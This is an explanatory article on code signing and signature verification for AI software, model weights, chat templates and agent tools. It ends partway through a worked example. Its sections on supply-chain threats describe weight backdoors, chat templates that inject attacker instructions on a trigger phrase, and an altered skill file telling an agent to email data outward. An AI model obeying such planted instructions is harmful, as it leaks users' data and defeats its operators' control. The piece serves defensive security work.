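# Code signing and signature verification for the software and model files of AI systems

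## What code signing is meant to prevent in an AI system

In code signing, a publisher attaches a cryptographic signature to its software, and a computer checks that signature before installing or running the software. The check shows who released the software and whether anyone has changed it since. Desktop and phone operating systems have long used code signing to keep out altered apps and drivers. An AI system needs it in more places, because a service built on a language model also loads model weights (the numbers the model learned in training) and often tools that the model can operate. A component is any file or set of files that the system loads and that can change what the system does.

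Code signing is meant to prevent malicious code injection, in which an attacker puts their own instructions into a component that the system will run. MITRE, a US nonprofit, describes this step in its catalog of attacks on AI as running malicious code "embedded in AI artifacts or software". For conventional systems, MITRE's *Code Signing* (2019) recommends verifying signatures against trusted sources so that untrusted code does not execute. The argument is that if publishers sign every component, and machines check every component before running it, injected code cannot run.

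### A signed server and an altered copy

Suppose a developer finishes a new version of a company's inference server, the program that loads a model and answers users' requests. A build pipeline, the automated process that turns source code into released files, produces a single file. The pipeline computes the file's hash, a short fixed-length value that in practice changes whenever the file does. It then uses the hash and a private key, called the signing key, to compute a signature. Only someone with the signing key can make a signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. The pipeline uploads the file and its signature to the company's storage. The company's machines already hold a certificate, a signed statement that the public key belongs to the release team.

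That night an attacker with a stolen storage password replaces the file. The new copy answers requests normally but also sends every conversation to an outside address. In the morning a machine downloads the file and tries to verify it by recomputing the hash, checking the signature over that hash, and checking that the company's policy accepts the signer. The altered file has a different hash, which doesn't match the old signature, so the machine does not start the server. Engineers say that such a machine fails closed, meaning it does not run a component if the check fails or cannot be completed.

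The attacker could sign the altered file with their own key. The signature would be mathematically valid, but the machine would still reject the file because the policy does not list the attacker as a signer.

### Checksums, encryption and malware scans

Several other protections resemble code signing but guard against different problems. One is a plain checksum, a short value that a publisher posts beside a file so that downloaders can check their copy against it. It catches errors caused by a failing disk or a broken download. It does little against the attacker in the example, who could have replaced both the file and its checksum in the same storage so that they still matched. A checksum helps against an attacker only if it comes from somewhere the attacker cannot write to. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) therefore tells organizations to consider whether "trustworthy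 checksums" are available from developers and vendors. A signature can accompany the file through untrusted storage, and it also ties the file to the holder of a particular key.

Encryption hides a file's contents, which signing does not do. A company might encrypt its model weights so that a thief cannot use them. But encryption by itself does not show where a file came from. If a machine publishes a public key for receiving encrypted files, an attacker can encrypt a malicious file to that key just as easily as the developer can encrypt a good one.

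A malware scanner checks files from any publisher, signed or not, for known malicious patterns or suspicious behavior. Signature verification does not check whether a file is malicious. If the developer's own source code already contained a backdoor before the pipeline signed it, the signature would still match. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) notes in its guidance on AI supply chains that hashes and signatures verify a file against its source but do not detect changes made before publication.

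Scanners have gaps too. According to the Australian guidance, malicious model files continue to reach popular sharing platforms without being flagged by security checks, and antivirus software may not look inside a model's weights. Google argued in October 2023 that inspecting a model is not enough to determine whether someone has injected bad behavior, and compared the task to reverse engineering a program to find malware. These gaps are a reason to want evidence of where a model came from, which a scan cannot supply, in addition to scanning.

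### Where an attacker can insert code

The inference server is one component in a stack. An attacker can reach a component while its publisher builds it, while it is in storage, or while a machine downloads or loads it. The easiest stage to attack differs from layer to layer.

Firmware is the lowest layer of software. It consists of small programs stored on the motherboard, the graphics processor (GPU) and other devices, some of which run before the operating system starts. An attacker can tamper with a firmware update during the vendor's build process or on its way to the machine. Someone who already has administrator rights may be able to rewrite the stored firmware directly. NIST warns that altered boot firmware can make malicious code persistent or permanently disable the device. It suggests verifying every update before applying it and preventing unauthorized processes from modifying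 the firmware. AI hardware increases the exposure because, as the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out, specialized accelerators have their own firmware and drivers.

The next layer is the operating system, where an attacker can alter the installation image in storage or change system files on disk after installation, so that the machine loads the altered files the next time it starts. This layer is especially important because the operating system usually carries out the checks on everything above it. A GPU driver, the software through which the operating system controls the processor that runs the model, typically runs with similar privileges. Attackers can compromise a driver when the vendor builds it, replace it during download, or get the operating system to load a driver of their own. MITRE's example of what signature enforcement stops is a driver written to modify system memory,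 which fails to load because it has no valid signature.

Most AI services run in containers. Each container starts from an image, a bundle of a program and the files it needs, which machines download from a shared store called a registry. An attacker who can write to the registry can upload an altered image, and every machine that downloads it will run the attacker's code. Attackers can also get code in during the build, because an image is usually built on someone else's base image.

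The container includes Python packages, the libraries from which developers assemble most AI software. An attacker may take over a publisher's build pipeline or account. A developer may also download the wrong package, because attackers register names that resemble popular ones. The Australian guidance describes a 2024 case in which people who installed a compromised release of an AI library also installed cryptocurrency-mining malware, so the attacker did not have to break into their machines.

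MITRE's *Model*, an entry on attacks through downloaded models, notes that loading a model often requires executing saved code. An attacker can add instructions when someone packages the model for distribution, or hide them in a preprocessing step, and they run when a user opens the file. An attacker can also do harm without adding code, by modifying the weights to plant a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave on certain inputs while it performs normally on the rest. This may happen during training, which Google proposes treating as a kind of build with training data as one of its inputs, or on the public hub that stores finished models. Google recommended model signing partly to discourage hub owners from replacing the models they host.

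Agent tools, the top layer, are programs that a model can call to search files, send email or run commands. A tool consists of code and, usually, a text description that the model reads to decide when and how to use it. Changing either one can change what the agent does. An attacker can compromise a tool's build, or replace the tool in storage or during download. If an agent fetches tools or their descriptions from a remote server at startup, the attacker can also alter them as they load, long after anyone reviewed them.

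*Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, lists compromised development tools, tampered libraries and pre-trained models as the main ways attackers get in. All three arrive when a developer installs or downloads something useful during ordinary work.

### The control in official guidance

The most detailed official wording comes from NIST's Special Publication 800-53, a catalog of security and privacy controls for information systems. Two of its controls concern signatures directly, and each applies to components that the organization chooses. SI-7(15), "Code Authentication", requires the organization to use cryptographic mechanisms to authenticate the chosen software or firmware components "prior to installation". CM-14, "Signed Components", requires it to prevent installation of the chosen components unless it has verified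 that each one is "digitally signed using a certificate that is recognized and approved by the organization". In the accompanying discussion, NIST calls code signing an effective protection against malicious code and adds that organizations using it should consider how they manage their keys.

This wording dates from 2020 and is still current. In August 2025, NIST issued Release 5.2.0 of the catalog to improve the security of software updates and patches (NIST, 2025). The list of changes in *Public Comments on SP 800-53 Controls* (NIST, 2016), a page that NIST still updates, does not include SI-7(15) or CM-14.

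The release did revise a neighboring control, SI-7(12), on checking integrity before execution. The 2020 text covered only software that users install themselves. The version in Open Security Architecture's *SI-07 Software, Firmware, and Information Integrity*, an independent copy of the catalog, covers whatever software the organization names. Both signature controls apply at installation, so an organization could satisfy them by checking a package only once, on arrival, even if an attacker later altered it on disk. SI-7(12) applies at execution but requires only an integrity check, which can be done with a trustworthy checksum and no signature. None of these controls alone is therefore enough to support the claim that injected code cannot run.

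NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* sets out starting selections of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Open Security Architecture's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5 Control Catalogue* lists SI-7(15) only in the high-impact selection and CM-14 in none of the three. It also lists two related controls only in the high-impact selection, SI-7(2), on automatically notifying staff of a violation, and SI-7(5), on responding automatically, for instance by shutting the system down.

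FedRAMP, the US program that authorizes cloud services for federal agencies, goes further at its High level. Its rules, as reproduced in Cloudaware's *SI-7(15) Code Authentication (H)*, fill in the blank in SI-7(15) with all software and firmware inside the system's boundary. They also include CM-14, but according to Cloudaware's *CM-14 Signed Components (H)*, where signatures are unavailable, a provider may use hashes or self-signed certificates, in which the key's owner vouches for itself. That is a considerable concession, because a hash alone does not identify who released the file.

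None of this wording mentions model weights. The broader control SI-7 covers "software, firmware, and information", so an organization can apply it to weights however it classifies them. The two signature controls, SI-7(15) and CM-14, name only software and firmware. NIST is working on overlays, which are selections of controls tailored to AI systems, and these could settle whether the signature controls apply to weights. In a January 2026 outline of the first overlay, for predictive AI, NIST (2026) listed machine learning frameworks, libraries and containers among the parts to manage. It proposed SI-7, SI-7(5) and a control on provenance (records of where a component came from), but neither signature control. NIST called the list incomplete, so it may still add them. It had planned a full draft by the third quarter of fiscal 2026, but in October 2026 the project page still offered only a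 concept paper and the outline. The page is now titled NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, after an executive order changed the government's vocabulary.

The Australian centre released its guidance, which addresses AI directly, in October 2025 with agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, and updated it in March 2026. For models, the guidance recommends checking integrity with checksums, hashes or digital signatures, and keeping a registry of versions that the organization has verified, tested and approved. For AI software, it recommends malware scanning along with checksums, signatures or provenance tracking. It recommends signatures specifically only for drivers and firmware, together with verified boot, in which a machine checks its own startup software. The guidance is advisory and leaves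 each organization to set priorities based on its own risk assessment.

According to the copy of MITRE's AI catalog in PromptRiskDB, a database of AI threats, code signing guarantees that nobody has manipulated a model since it was signed. This is a narrower claim than the argument that signing stops injected code from running.

### The argument in seven premises

That guarantee prevents injected code from running only if seven premises are all true. If any one is false, an attacker can run injected code.

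1. Nobody can forge a signature. Without the signing key, an attacker cannot produce a signature that matches an altered inference server, or build a second file that fits the original signature.
2. Signatures cover everything that can change the system's behavior. A signed server that loads an unsigned model, package or tool description leaves the attacker a place to work.
3. The bytes that the machine checks are the bytes that it runs. Nobody can swap the file between the check and the moment of loading.
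4. The machine accepts only the right signer for each component. A valid signature from a stranger does not count, and neither does one from a known publisher with no business releasing that component.
5. Only authorized parties can use the signing key, and its owner can withdraw an exposed key. Withdrawal takes the form of revocation, a declaration that a key or certificate is no longer valid before its expiry date.
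6. The signer signs only what it meant to release. The 2026 attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, turned on this premise.
7. A failed check stops execution, and somebody notices. If the machine logs a warning and starts the server anyway, the attacker's code runs. If it refuses and nobody looks into why, the attacker can keep trying.

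## How a digital signature reveals a changed file

Whether anyone can forge a signature depends on the hash function, the signature algorithm, and the program that checks the result. Signature algorithms work on numbers of at most about a thousand digits, but a file of model weights can run to hundreds of gigabytes, so publishers sign the file's hash instead. The signature therefore protects the file only as well as the hash function does.

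### What the hash must guarantee

SHA-256, a hash function that many signing tools use, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash. Changing a single weight in a model changes about half of those bits. Different files with the same hash must exist, because there are far more possible files than possible hashes, so the method's security depends on nobody being able to find them.

Second-preimage resistance means that someone given a file cannot find a different file with the same hash. The attacker who replaced the inference server would have needed such a file, because the developer had already signed the hash of the genuine server. Finding one by trial and error would take about 2^256 attempts with SHA-256.

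Collision resistance means that nobody can find two different files with the same hash, even when free to choose both. Finding such a pair takes less work than matching the hash of a given file, because each new candidate can match any of the earlier ones. For the same reason, two people in a room of 23 probably share a birthday, though probably none of them shares yours. Finding a collision in SHA-256 would take about 2^128 attempts, which is still infeasible.

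Collisions are dangerous when an attacker can supply the file that the publisher signs. Suppose an outside contributor prepares a harmless library and a malicious one with the same hash. The publisher reviews the harmless library and signs it. The contributor then attaches that signature to the malicious library, and verification succeeds because the hashes match.

### A signature worked with small numbers

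An example with small numbers shows how RSA, one of the oldest signature algorithms, works. The publisher picks two prime numbers, 61 and 53, and multiplies them to get n = 3233. The publisher also picks a public exponent, e = 17. The private exponent d must be chosen so that 17 × d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (61 − 1) × (53 − 1) = 3120. Here d = 2753 works, because 17 × 2753 = 46,801 = 15 × 3120 + 1. The public key is 3233 and 17, and the signing key is 2753.

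Suppose the file's hash is 65. The publisher raises it to the power d and keeps the remainder after division by n, an operation written "mod n":

65^2753 mod 3233 = 588

The publisher releases the file with the signature 588. A machine that receives them hashes the file itself and then uses the public key to compute:

588^17 mod 3233 = 65

The condition on d guarantees that raising a number to the power d and then to the power e gives back the original number. If the file is unchanged, the hash the machine computes is also 65 and the check succeeds. If someone has altered the file so that it hashes to 66, the numbers differ and the machine rejects the file.

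To forge a signature for the altered file, an attacker needs a number whose 17th power leaves a remainder of 66 when divided by 3233. With numbers this small, they could try every possibility, or factor 3233 into 61 and 53 and calculate d as the publisher did. Real RSA keys usually have an n of 2048 or 3072 bits, which is 617 or 925 decimal digits. Nobody has publicly shown how to factor such a number with existing computers.

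Plain RSA has a second weakness that large keys don't fix. Anyone can square the signature 588 to get 3046 (mod 3233), which is a valid signature for the hash 65² mod 3233 = 992. An attacker can also choose a signature first and compute the hash it matches. Since 2^17 mod 3233 = 1752, the number 2 is a valid signature for any file that hashes to 1752. The attacker would still have to find a file with the right hash, but real systems add further protection with padding. Before signing, the publisher places the hash in a prescribed layout that fills the whole length of n, and the machine checks the layout as well as the hash. Multiplying two padded numbers almost never produces another number with a correct layout.

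### RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519

ECDSA and Ed25519 use arithmetic on the points of an elliptic curve instead of relying on factoring. The signing key is a number d, and the public key is the point Q = dG, which the publisher gets by adding a fixed starting point G to itself d times. Computing Q from d is quick, but recovering d from Q is supposed to be infeasible. ECDSA can use several curves, most often P-256. A P-256 signature is about 64 bytes, compared with 384 bytes for 3072-bit RSA, although RSA signatures are usually faster to check.

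ECDSA needs a fresh secret number for every signature. If the signer uses the same number twice, anyone can use basic algebra to calculate the signing key from the two signatures. Sony made this mistake when signing software for the PlayStation 3, and in December 2010 a group of hackers showed that they could recover the key. Ed25519 avoids the problem by deriving the secret number from the signing key and the message.

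### A certificate forged through a weak hash

Flame, espionage malware that researchers discovered in 2012, carried a signature that appeared to come from Microsoft. The forgery exploited a weakness in MD5, an older hash function that produces 128-bit hashes. Researchers published MD5 collisions in 2004, and in 2008 researchers used a collision to create a fake certificate authority, an organization that issues certificates. Microsoft then stopped public authorities from using MD5 but overlooked one of its own services, which issued licensing certificates to business customers.

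A certificate is a signed file, so attackers can use a hash collision to forge one too. The attackers prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one an ordinary licensing certificate and the other suitable for signing code. Microsoft's service signed the ordinary one, and the attackers copied the signature onto the other. According to *Microsoft certification authority signing certificates added to the Untrusted Certificate Store* (Ness, 2012), the forged certificate's chain led up to the Microsoft Root Authority, which Windows trusts. Microsoft's engineers noticed that the forged certificate lacked the extension fields found in every certificate the service normally issued (Microsoft, 2012).

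Attackers did not have to steal Microsoft's signing key. Microsoft's *Security Advisory 2718704* (2012) explains that on Windows Vista and later, an attacker needed both a licensing certificate and a hash collision. Older versions of Windows required no collision because they wrongly trusted code signed with an ordinary licensing certificate.

### Checking programs that accepted bad signatures

A program can make mistakes when verifying signatures even if the underlying mathematics is sound. In January 2020, Microsoft fixed a flaw in Windows, CVE-2020-0601, that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had reported. Windows allowed a certificate to specify its own elliptic curve settings, including the starting point G. When Windows compared a certificate with one it already trusted, it checked that the public key Q was the same but did not check G. An attacker could therefore set G equal to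 Q and choose 1 as the signing key, since 1 × Q = Q. With a signing key that matched the trusted public key, the attacker could sign malware in the name of a trusted publisher.

A flaw in Java, CVE-2022-21449, was easy to exploit. An ECDSA signature consists of two numbers, and the standard requires a verifier to reject the signature if either is zero. Java versions 15 to 18 left out this check. When both numbers were zero, the calculation multiplied everything by zero and ended by comparing zero with zero, so Java accepted the signature for any file and any ECDSA public key. Oracle released a fix in April 2022.

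Recent flaws in Cosign, a widely used tool for signing container images and other files, were less serious. Cosign belongs to the open-source project Sigstore, which also runs a transparency log, a public record of signatures that nobody can edit unnoticed. Cosign can pack a signature and its log entry into one bundle. NIST's *CVE-2026-22703* (2026) lists one such flaw, published in January, in how Cosign checked these bundles. The advisory in Docker's *CVE-2026-22703* explains that Cosign could accept a bundle whose log entry belonged to an unrelated file. An attacker still needed a stolen signing key or login, but the flaw let them use it without leaving the log entry that might have exposed them.

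Cosign's developers also fixed an error in how Cosign handled expiry dates. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-24122*, it could accept a signature that depended on an expired issuing certificate. Users of Sigstore's public service were unaffected, but companies running private versions may have been exposed. Cybersecurity Help's *Security features bypass in Cosign* (2026) describes a third flaw, from April. Faulty error handling could make Cosign accept the wrong type of signed statement about a file. Cybersecurity Help rated the flaw medium severity and knew of no public exploit.

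Updating the verifier fixes flaws like these, but a machine may use its faulty verifier to check the update.

### Attacks on the signature algorithms

RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 are all vulnerable to quantum computers. In 1994, the mathematician Peter Shor published a quantum algorithm that efficiently factors large numbers and solves the elliptic curve problem. A large enough quantum computer could use it to calculate a signing key from the public key, but no such machine exists yet. Hash functions are much less vulnerable, because the best general quantum search still needs about 2^128 steps to find a second preimage for SHA-256, down from 2^256.

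OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on December 5, 2026, that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had informed the US government and saw no immediate threat to the public. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that a new and valid discovery affected algorithms in current use but would not name the algorithms.

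On December 2, the NSA told operators of national security systems, the government's classified and military networks, to find and remove several unapproved algorithms. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that these include some that publishers widely use to sign software. The NSA's guidance did not describe the algorithms as broken, and it suggested that 3072-bit RSA may serve as a stopgap. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who inferred that P-256 and Ed25519 are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, because otherwise the announcement would make little sense without a leap in quantum hardware. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had received a briefing and warned more broadly about all RSA and elliptic curve cryptography.

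Google's actions fit Valsorda's narrower reading. According to Google's *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), Chrome will stop trusting certificate authorities that use P-256 keys on March 15, 2027. This applies to website certificates, not code signing, but P-256 is common in both, and Cosign creates P-256 keys by default. This evidence doesn't prove that anyone can forge a P-256 signature today, but it gives a publisher choosing a new signing key in December 2026 good reason to avoid P-256 and Ed25519.

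If the inference is right, replacing one P-256 key with another would not help, because an attacker could calculate the new private key from the new public key. The publisher would have to switch to a different algorithm, and every machine would have to stop accepting the old public key. Otherwise, an attacker could still forge signatures that those machines would accept.

### Signatures designed to resist quantum computers

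The NSA approves ML-DSA for signing anything, including software and firmware, but requires its strongest version, ML-DSA-87. It approves two other schemes, LMS and XMSS, for software and firmware only.

ML-DSA relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The public key consists of a grid of numbers A and a list of numbers t = A·s + e, where s and e are secret lists of small numbers. Without e, anyone could find s by solving ordinary linear equations, but the small errors make this very hard. To sign a file, the publisher picks a random list y, computes A·y, and hashes the leading digits of the result together with the file's contents to get a challenge c. The signature contains c and z = y + c·s. If z would reveal something about s, the publisher starts again with a new y. To verify the signature, a machine computes A·z − c·t. This equals A·y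 apart from the small term c·e, so the leading digits agree, and hashing them with the file gives c again. If the file has changed, the hash no longer matches c.

LMS and XMSS need only a secure hash function. The publisher creates many one-time keys, each able to sign one file, and hashes their public halves together in pairs until one value remains, which is the public key. Each signature includes the hashes that connect its one-time key to the public key. A set of 2^20 one-time keys is enough for about a million releases.

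Using a one-time key twice can let an attacker forge a signature, so the publisher must keep a reliable record of which keys it has used, and restoring an old backup could erase part of that record. This requirement conflicts with normal practice for the secure hardware that holds signing keys. Entrust's *NSA Announces Update to Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0* (2024) points out that companies typically install this hardware in pairs and back it up.

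| Scheme | Problem that protects it | Approximate signature size | Would a large quantum computer break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA, 3072-bit | Factoring | 384 bytes | Yes |
| ECDSA with P-256 | Elliptic curve discrete logarithm | 64 bytes | Yes |
| Ed25519 | Elliptic curve discrete logarithm | 64 bytes | Yes |
| ML-DSA-87 | Structured lattices | 4,627 bytes | No practical attack known |
| LMS and XMSS | Security of the hash function | Typically 1,000 to 3,000 bytes | No practical attack known |

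The larger signatures make no practical difference to a model file of many gigabytes, but they can be awkward in firmware, where the program that checks the signature may have only a few kilobytes of memory.

In November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks the kind of structured lattice ML-DSA uses. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), whose members include ML-DSA co-designer Vadim Lyubashevsky, assessed the attack in *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). When the number of lattice blocks stays fixed and the size of each block, n, grows, the attack's running time grows roughly as n^(log n), far more slowly than cryptographers had expected. But ML-DSA keeps n at 256 and becomes stronger by adding blocks. The group estimated that attacking its smallest version would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, which makes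 the attack much less efficient than older attacks that are themselves impractical.

The group expects the attack to improve and does not know whether improvements will ever threaten ML-DSA. It mentions separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers and take slightly less than exponential time. HAWK, another candidate signature scheme, had survived two rounds of expert review. Anthropic had found in 2026 that its Claude Mythos model could halve HAWK's key strength after 60 hours of work.

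These results have not changed the official advice. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised organizations that already use ML-DSA to keep using it, and noted that some have begun to sign software with it. The review group recommends choosing the highest security level an application can support and making algorithms easy to replace.

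It also encourages combining schemes that depend on different mathematics. For example, a publisher could sign each release with both ML-DSA-87 and LMS. This helps only if machines require both signatures, because otherwise an attacker needs to forge only the weaker one.

### Deadlines for software and firmware signing

Encryption is in one way the more urgent problem, because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and read them once an attack becomes available. A forged signature is useful only while machines still accept the algorithm, but firmware can accept the same algorithm for many years because manufacturers often build the check into the hardware. The NSA gave software and firmware signing an early deadline for this reason. According to the schedule Entrust quotes, publishers were supposed to begin the transition immediately and prefer the new algorithms where available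 by 2025, and they must use them exclusively by 2030.

That schedule covers national security systems and the companies that supply them. New purchases for these systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from January 1, 2027, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Stern (2026), in slides for a National Cryptologic Foundation conference, said that all equipment on the systems should be able to use the new algorithms by 2030 and that the systems should be fully quantum-resistant by 2031. For cryptography more widely, the slides list 2035 as NIST's proposed date for disallowing public-key algorithms that quantum computers could break.

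Reports differ on a June 2026 executive order covering other federal systems. Otto reported that it moved the deadline for the whole transition from 2035 to 2030. Matishak and Martin reported that agencies still have until 2035 to finish, but must switch their most valuable and highest-impact systems to the new digital signatures by 2031. The second account is the safer guide to the order's code-signing requirements because it is more detailed and gives a separate date for signatures.

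These deadlines do not bind an AI company that signs its own models for its own machines. But OpenAI and Anthropic now aim to move their security to post-quantum cryptography in 2027, several years earlier than planned, according to Ma (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*.

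## Which parts of an AI system need a signature

A signature protects only the files it covers, so signatures must cover everything that can change the system's behavior. Publishers of conventional software can usually sign the programs and leave the data unsigned. But much of an AI system's behavior comes from files that most people would call data, and some of those files also contain instructions that the computer runs.

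NIST's two signature controls name only software and firmware, so an organization that follows their wording could sign its inference server but not its model. It is safer to sign any file that someone could alter to change what the system does.

### Model files that run code when they load

Python's pickle format is the clearest example of a data file that is also a program. Developers use it to save Python objects to disk, and PyTorch, a library for building models, has long used it to save weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and some of these make Python call a function named in the file. A harmless file might call a function that creates an empty grid of numbers, then fill the grid with weights. An attacker can instead name a function that runs operating system commands, which Python will call while loading the file, before anyone uses the model. The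 rest of the file can then load a working model, so the user notices nothing.

*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have already used malicious pickle files to steal credentials and to open connections for running commands on a victim's machine. Recent versions of PyTorch limit which functions a pickle file may call, but developers can turn this limit off, and many older programs don't have it.

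Pickle files also spread as developers build on each other's models. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traces one text classifier that a security scanner had flagged because of its pickle file. Other developers had trained it further to make 24 new models. Only four of those had switched to safetensors, a format designed to hold weights without instructions.

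A model repository can also include Python files, which developers need when standard libraries cannot build a new model design from a configuration file. Hugging Face, which runs the largest public model hub, maintains the model-loading library Transformers. Transformers will download and run these files if the user sets trust_remote_code to true. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model whose repository includes a Python file that can run when a user loads the model this way. Such code has the same access to the machine as any other Python program the user starts.

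Their January 2026 study measured how common this is on five hubs. On the three largest, they selected repositories that had a custom-code tag or contained Python files with names the loading libraries recognize. Every repository on the two smallest hubs relied on custom code.

| Hub | Share with custom code | Repositories with custom code | All repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 1.7% | 36,697 | 2.1 million |
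| OpenCSG | 3.2% | 6,165 | 193,000 |
| ModelScope | 4.6% | 3,193 | 69,000 |
| PyTorch Hub | 100% | 26 | 26 |
| OpenMMLab | 100% | 16 | 16 |

That makes about 46,000 repositories, although the total probably includes some models more than once, because OpenCSG added a feature in 2024 for copying repositories from other hubs. These figures also measure repositories rather than downloads, so an abandoned experiment has the same weight as DeepSeek-R1.

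Many Python files in a repository never run. One study traced function calls, starting from the files that a loading library opens, and found that 67,009 of 128,487 Python files could run while a model loads. Four tools then scanned those files, and on Hugging Face each tool flagged between 4.6% and 7.7% of the repositories with custom code.

These figures do not show how many models are malicious. Bandit, a tool that looks for risky Python code, produced the highest figure, but 78% of its findings concerned "assert" statements, a minor error-handling weakness. YARA, which searches for known malware patterns, mostly matched a pattern for a 3D graphics file format.

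Bandit also found 4,415 places on Hugging Face where code downloads other code without checking its integrity, a finding that matters more for signing. Most of these downloads were from Hugging Face and did not specify a fixed version, so the downloaded files could change at any time. If a signed Python file downloads and runs an unsigned one, the model's signature does not cover the downloaded code.

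Scanning does not reliably fill this gap. The researchers also tried four scanners of the kind used to check uploads to Hugging Face, which flagged nothing in the code that could run during loading. The code may have been clean, but these scanners mainly inspect saved model files, not the Python source beside them. In the online discussions the researchers read, many users didn't realize they were running code and assumed that trust_remote_code only allowed the library to load metadata.

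### Templates, weights and tool descriptions

A chat template is a small program that combines the messages in a conversation into the single continuous text a language model receives, and marks where each speaker begins. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a language with conditions and loops, so a template can add or drop text depending on what the user wrote.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) describes an attack that changes only the template in a GGUF file, a format that stores the template and weights together. The altered template adds the attacker's instructions when a trigger phrase appears, and otherwise behaves like the original. Automated scans on the largest model hub did not catch it. In *BadTemplate* (2026), another team used a template to hide instructions in the system prompt, the high-priority text that normally holds the developer's instructions. They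 tested this on nine models without retraining any.

The libraries that load models normally restrict what a template can do, so it can change the model's input but cannot open files or send data itself. But in 2024, researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a popular library for running GGUF models, ran templates without these restrictions. A malicious template could therefore run commands on the user's machine (CVE-2024-34359).

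Switching from pickle to safetensors prevents attacks that run code when a model is loaded, but the weights still need a signature. A safetensors file contains no code. It starts with a list of the names, shapes and positions of the model's grids of numbers, followed by the numbers themselves, which the library copies into memory. Those numbers determine how the model responds to every input, so an attacker who alters them can plant a backdoor. If the model writes software or operates tools, altered weights can lead it to produce malicious commands.

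Configuration files mostly hold settings, such as the number of layers in the model. In Transformers, a configuration file can also name the Python class that builds the model, and that class may be in a different repository. If the user has allowed remote code, anyone who can edit the configuration can choose which code runs.

AI agents also read instructions in plain English, such as tool descriptions and skill files. A skill file explains how to do a particular kind of task and sometimes comes with scripts. Suppose an attacker edits a skill for preparing expense reports, adding an instruction to email a copy to an outside address. A malware scanner would find no code in that instruction, but an agent with email access might follow it. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, 2026) cites earlier research in which carefully written descriptions biased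 agents' choice of tools.

All of these files need a signature, because changing any of them can change what the system does. The web pages and emails that an agent reads can also change what it does, but a company cannot require everyone who writes one to sign it, so malicious instructions in them require other defenses.

When an agent gets tool descriptions from a remote server, its operator can save the hash of the version that staff reviewed and reject any version with a different hash. Startup settings, such as command-line options, are outside a signed model folder, but an operator can put them in a separate signed file.

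### Signing a whole model folder

A model often consists of many files. If each is signed separately, an attacker could combine the template from one release with the weights from another, and every signature would still be valid. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) gives such mixing as one reason that file-by-file signing suits models poorly.

A manifest, a signed list of files with their hashes, solves the problem by covering all the files with one signature. In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, formalized a manifest format called OpenSSF Model Signing, or OMS. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain that it works with models of any size and file format. Developers usually create the signatures with a free program called model-signing,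 which works as follows:

1. The program hashes every file in the model's folder, usually with SHA-256. It can also divide very large files into pieces and hash each piece.
2. It builds the manifest by listing each file's path and hash.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about software. Publishers may eventually be able to add other information to this statement, such as a description of the model and its test results.
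4. It signs the statement and wraps the statement and signature together in a standard envelope.
5. It adds whatever a user will need for checking the signature, such as a public key or certificate, and saves the result as a Sigstore bundle. This is a separate file, called model.sig by default, that the publisher stores beside the model.

The model's own files do not change, so existing software can still load them. *Sentry* (2025), a paper on authenticating models and datasets, uses the same layers.

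According to Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), the program verifies a model by first checking the signature, then hashing the files again and comparing the results with the manifest. The user has to specify which key, certificate or login identity to accept, because the program has no sensible default.

Every file in a model has to match the version that was signed. When Red Hat signed a copy of IBM's Granite model and then deleted its configuration file, verification failed. Extra files are also dangerous, because a loading library may automatically run a Python file that an attacker has added. IBM therefore tells users to make sure, before verifying a Granite model, that nobody has added, removed or modified files.

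There are exceptions, each with its own risk. By default, the program ignores files that belong to Git, the system that tracks changes to a repository. This is safe only if the AI system never loads the ignored files. A user can also choose to verify only part of a model. The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, presents this as an advantage of hashing each file separately. Its guidance, *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), gives the example of a repository that offers the same model in both safetensors and pickle formats. Checking only the safetensors files saves time, but the user must then make sure that the loading library cannot load the unchecked pickle file instead.

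### A template with one changed byte

Suppose the company with the inference server releases a model with three files. Its chat template adds the company's safety instructions whenever a conversation has more than 0 messages. An attacker who can write to the company's storage changes the 0 to a 9. The attacker has changed one byte in a 16-gigabyte release, and the model now receives the safety instructions only in conversations with more than nine messages.

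A machine downloads the model and hashes each file. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash on the machine |
|---|---|---|
| model.safetensors | 4f9a…c210 | 4f9a…c210 |
| config.json | b07e…5d3c | b07e…5d3c |
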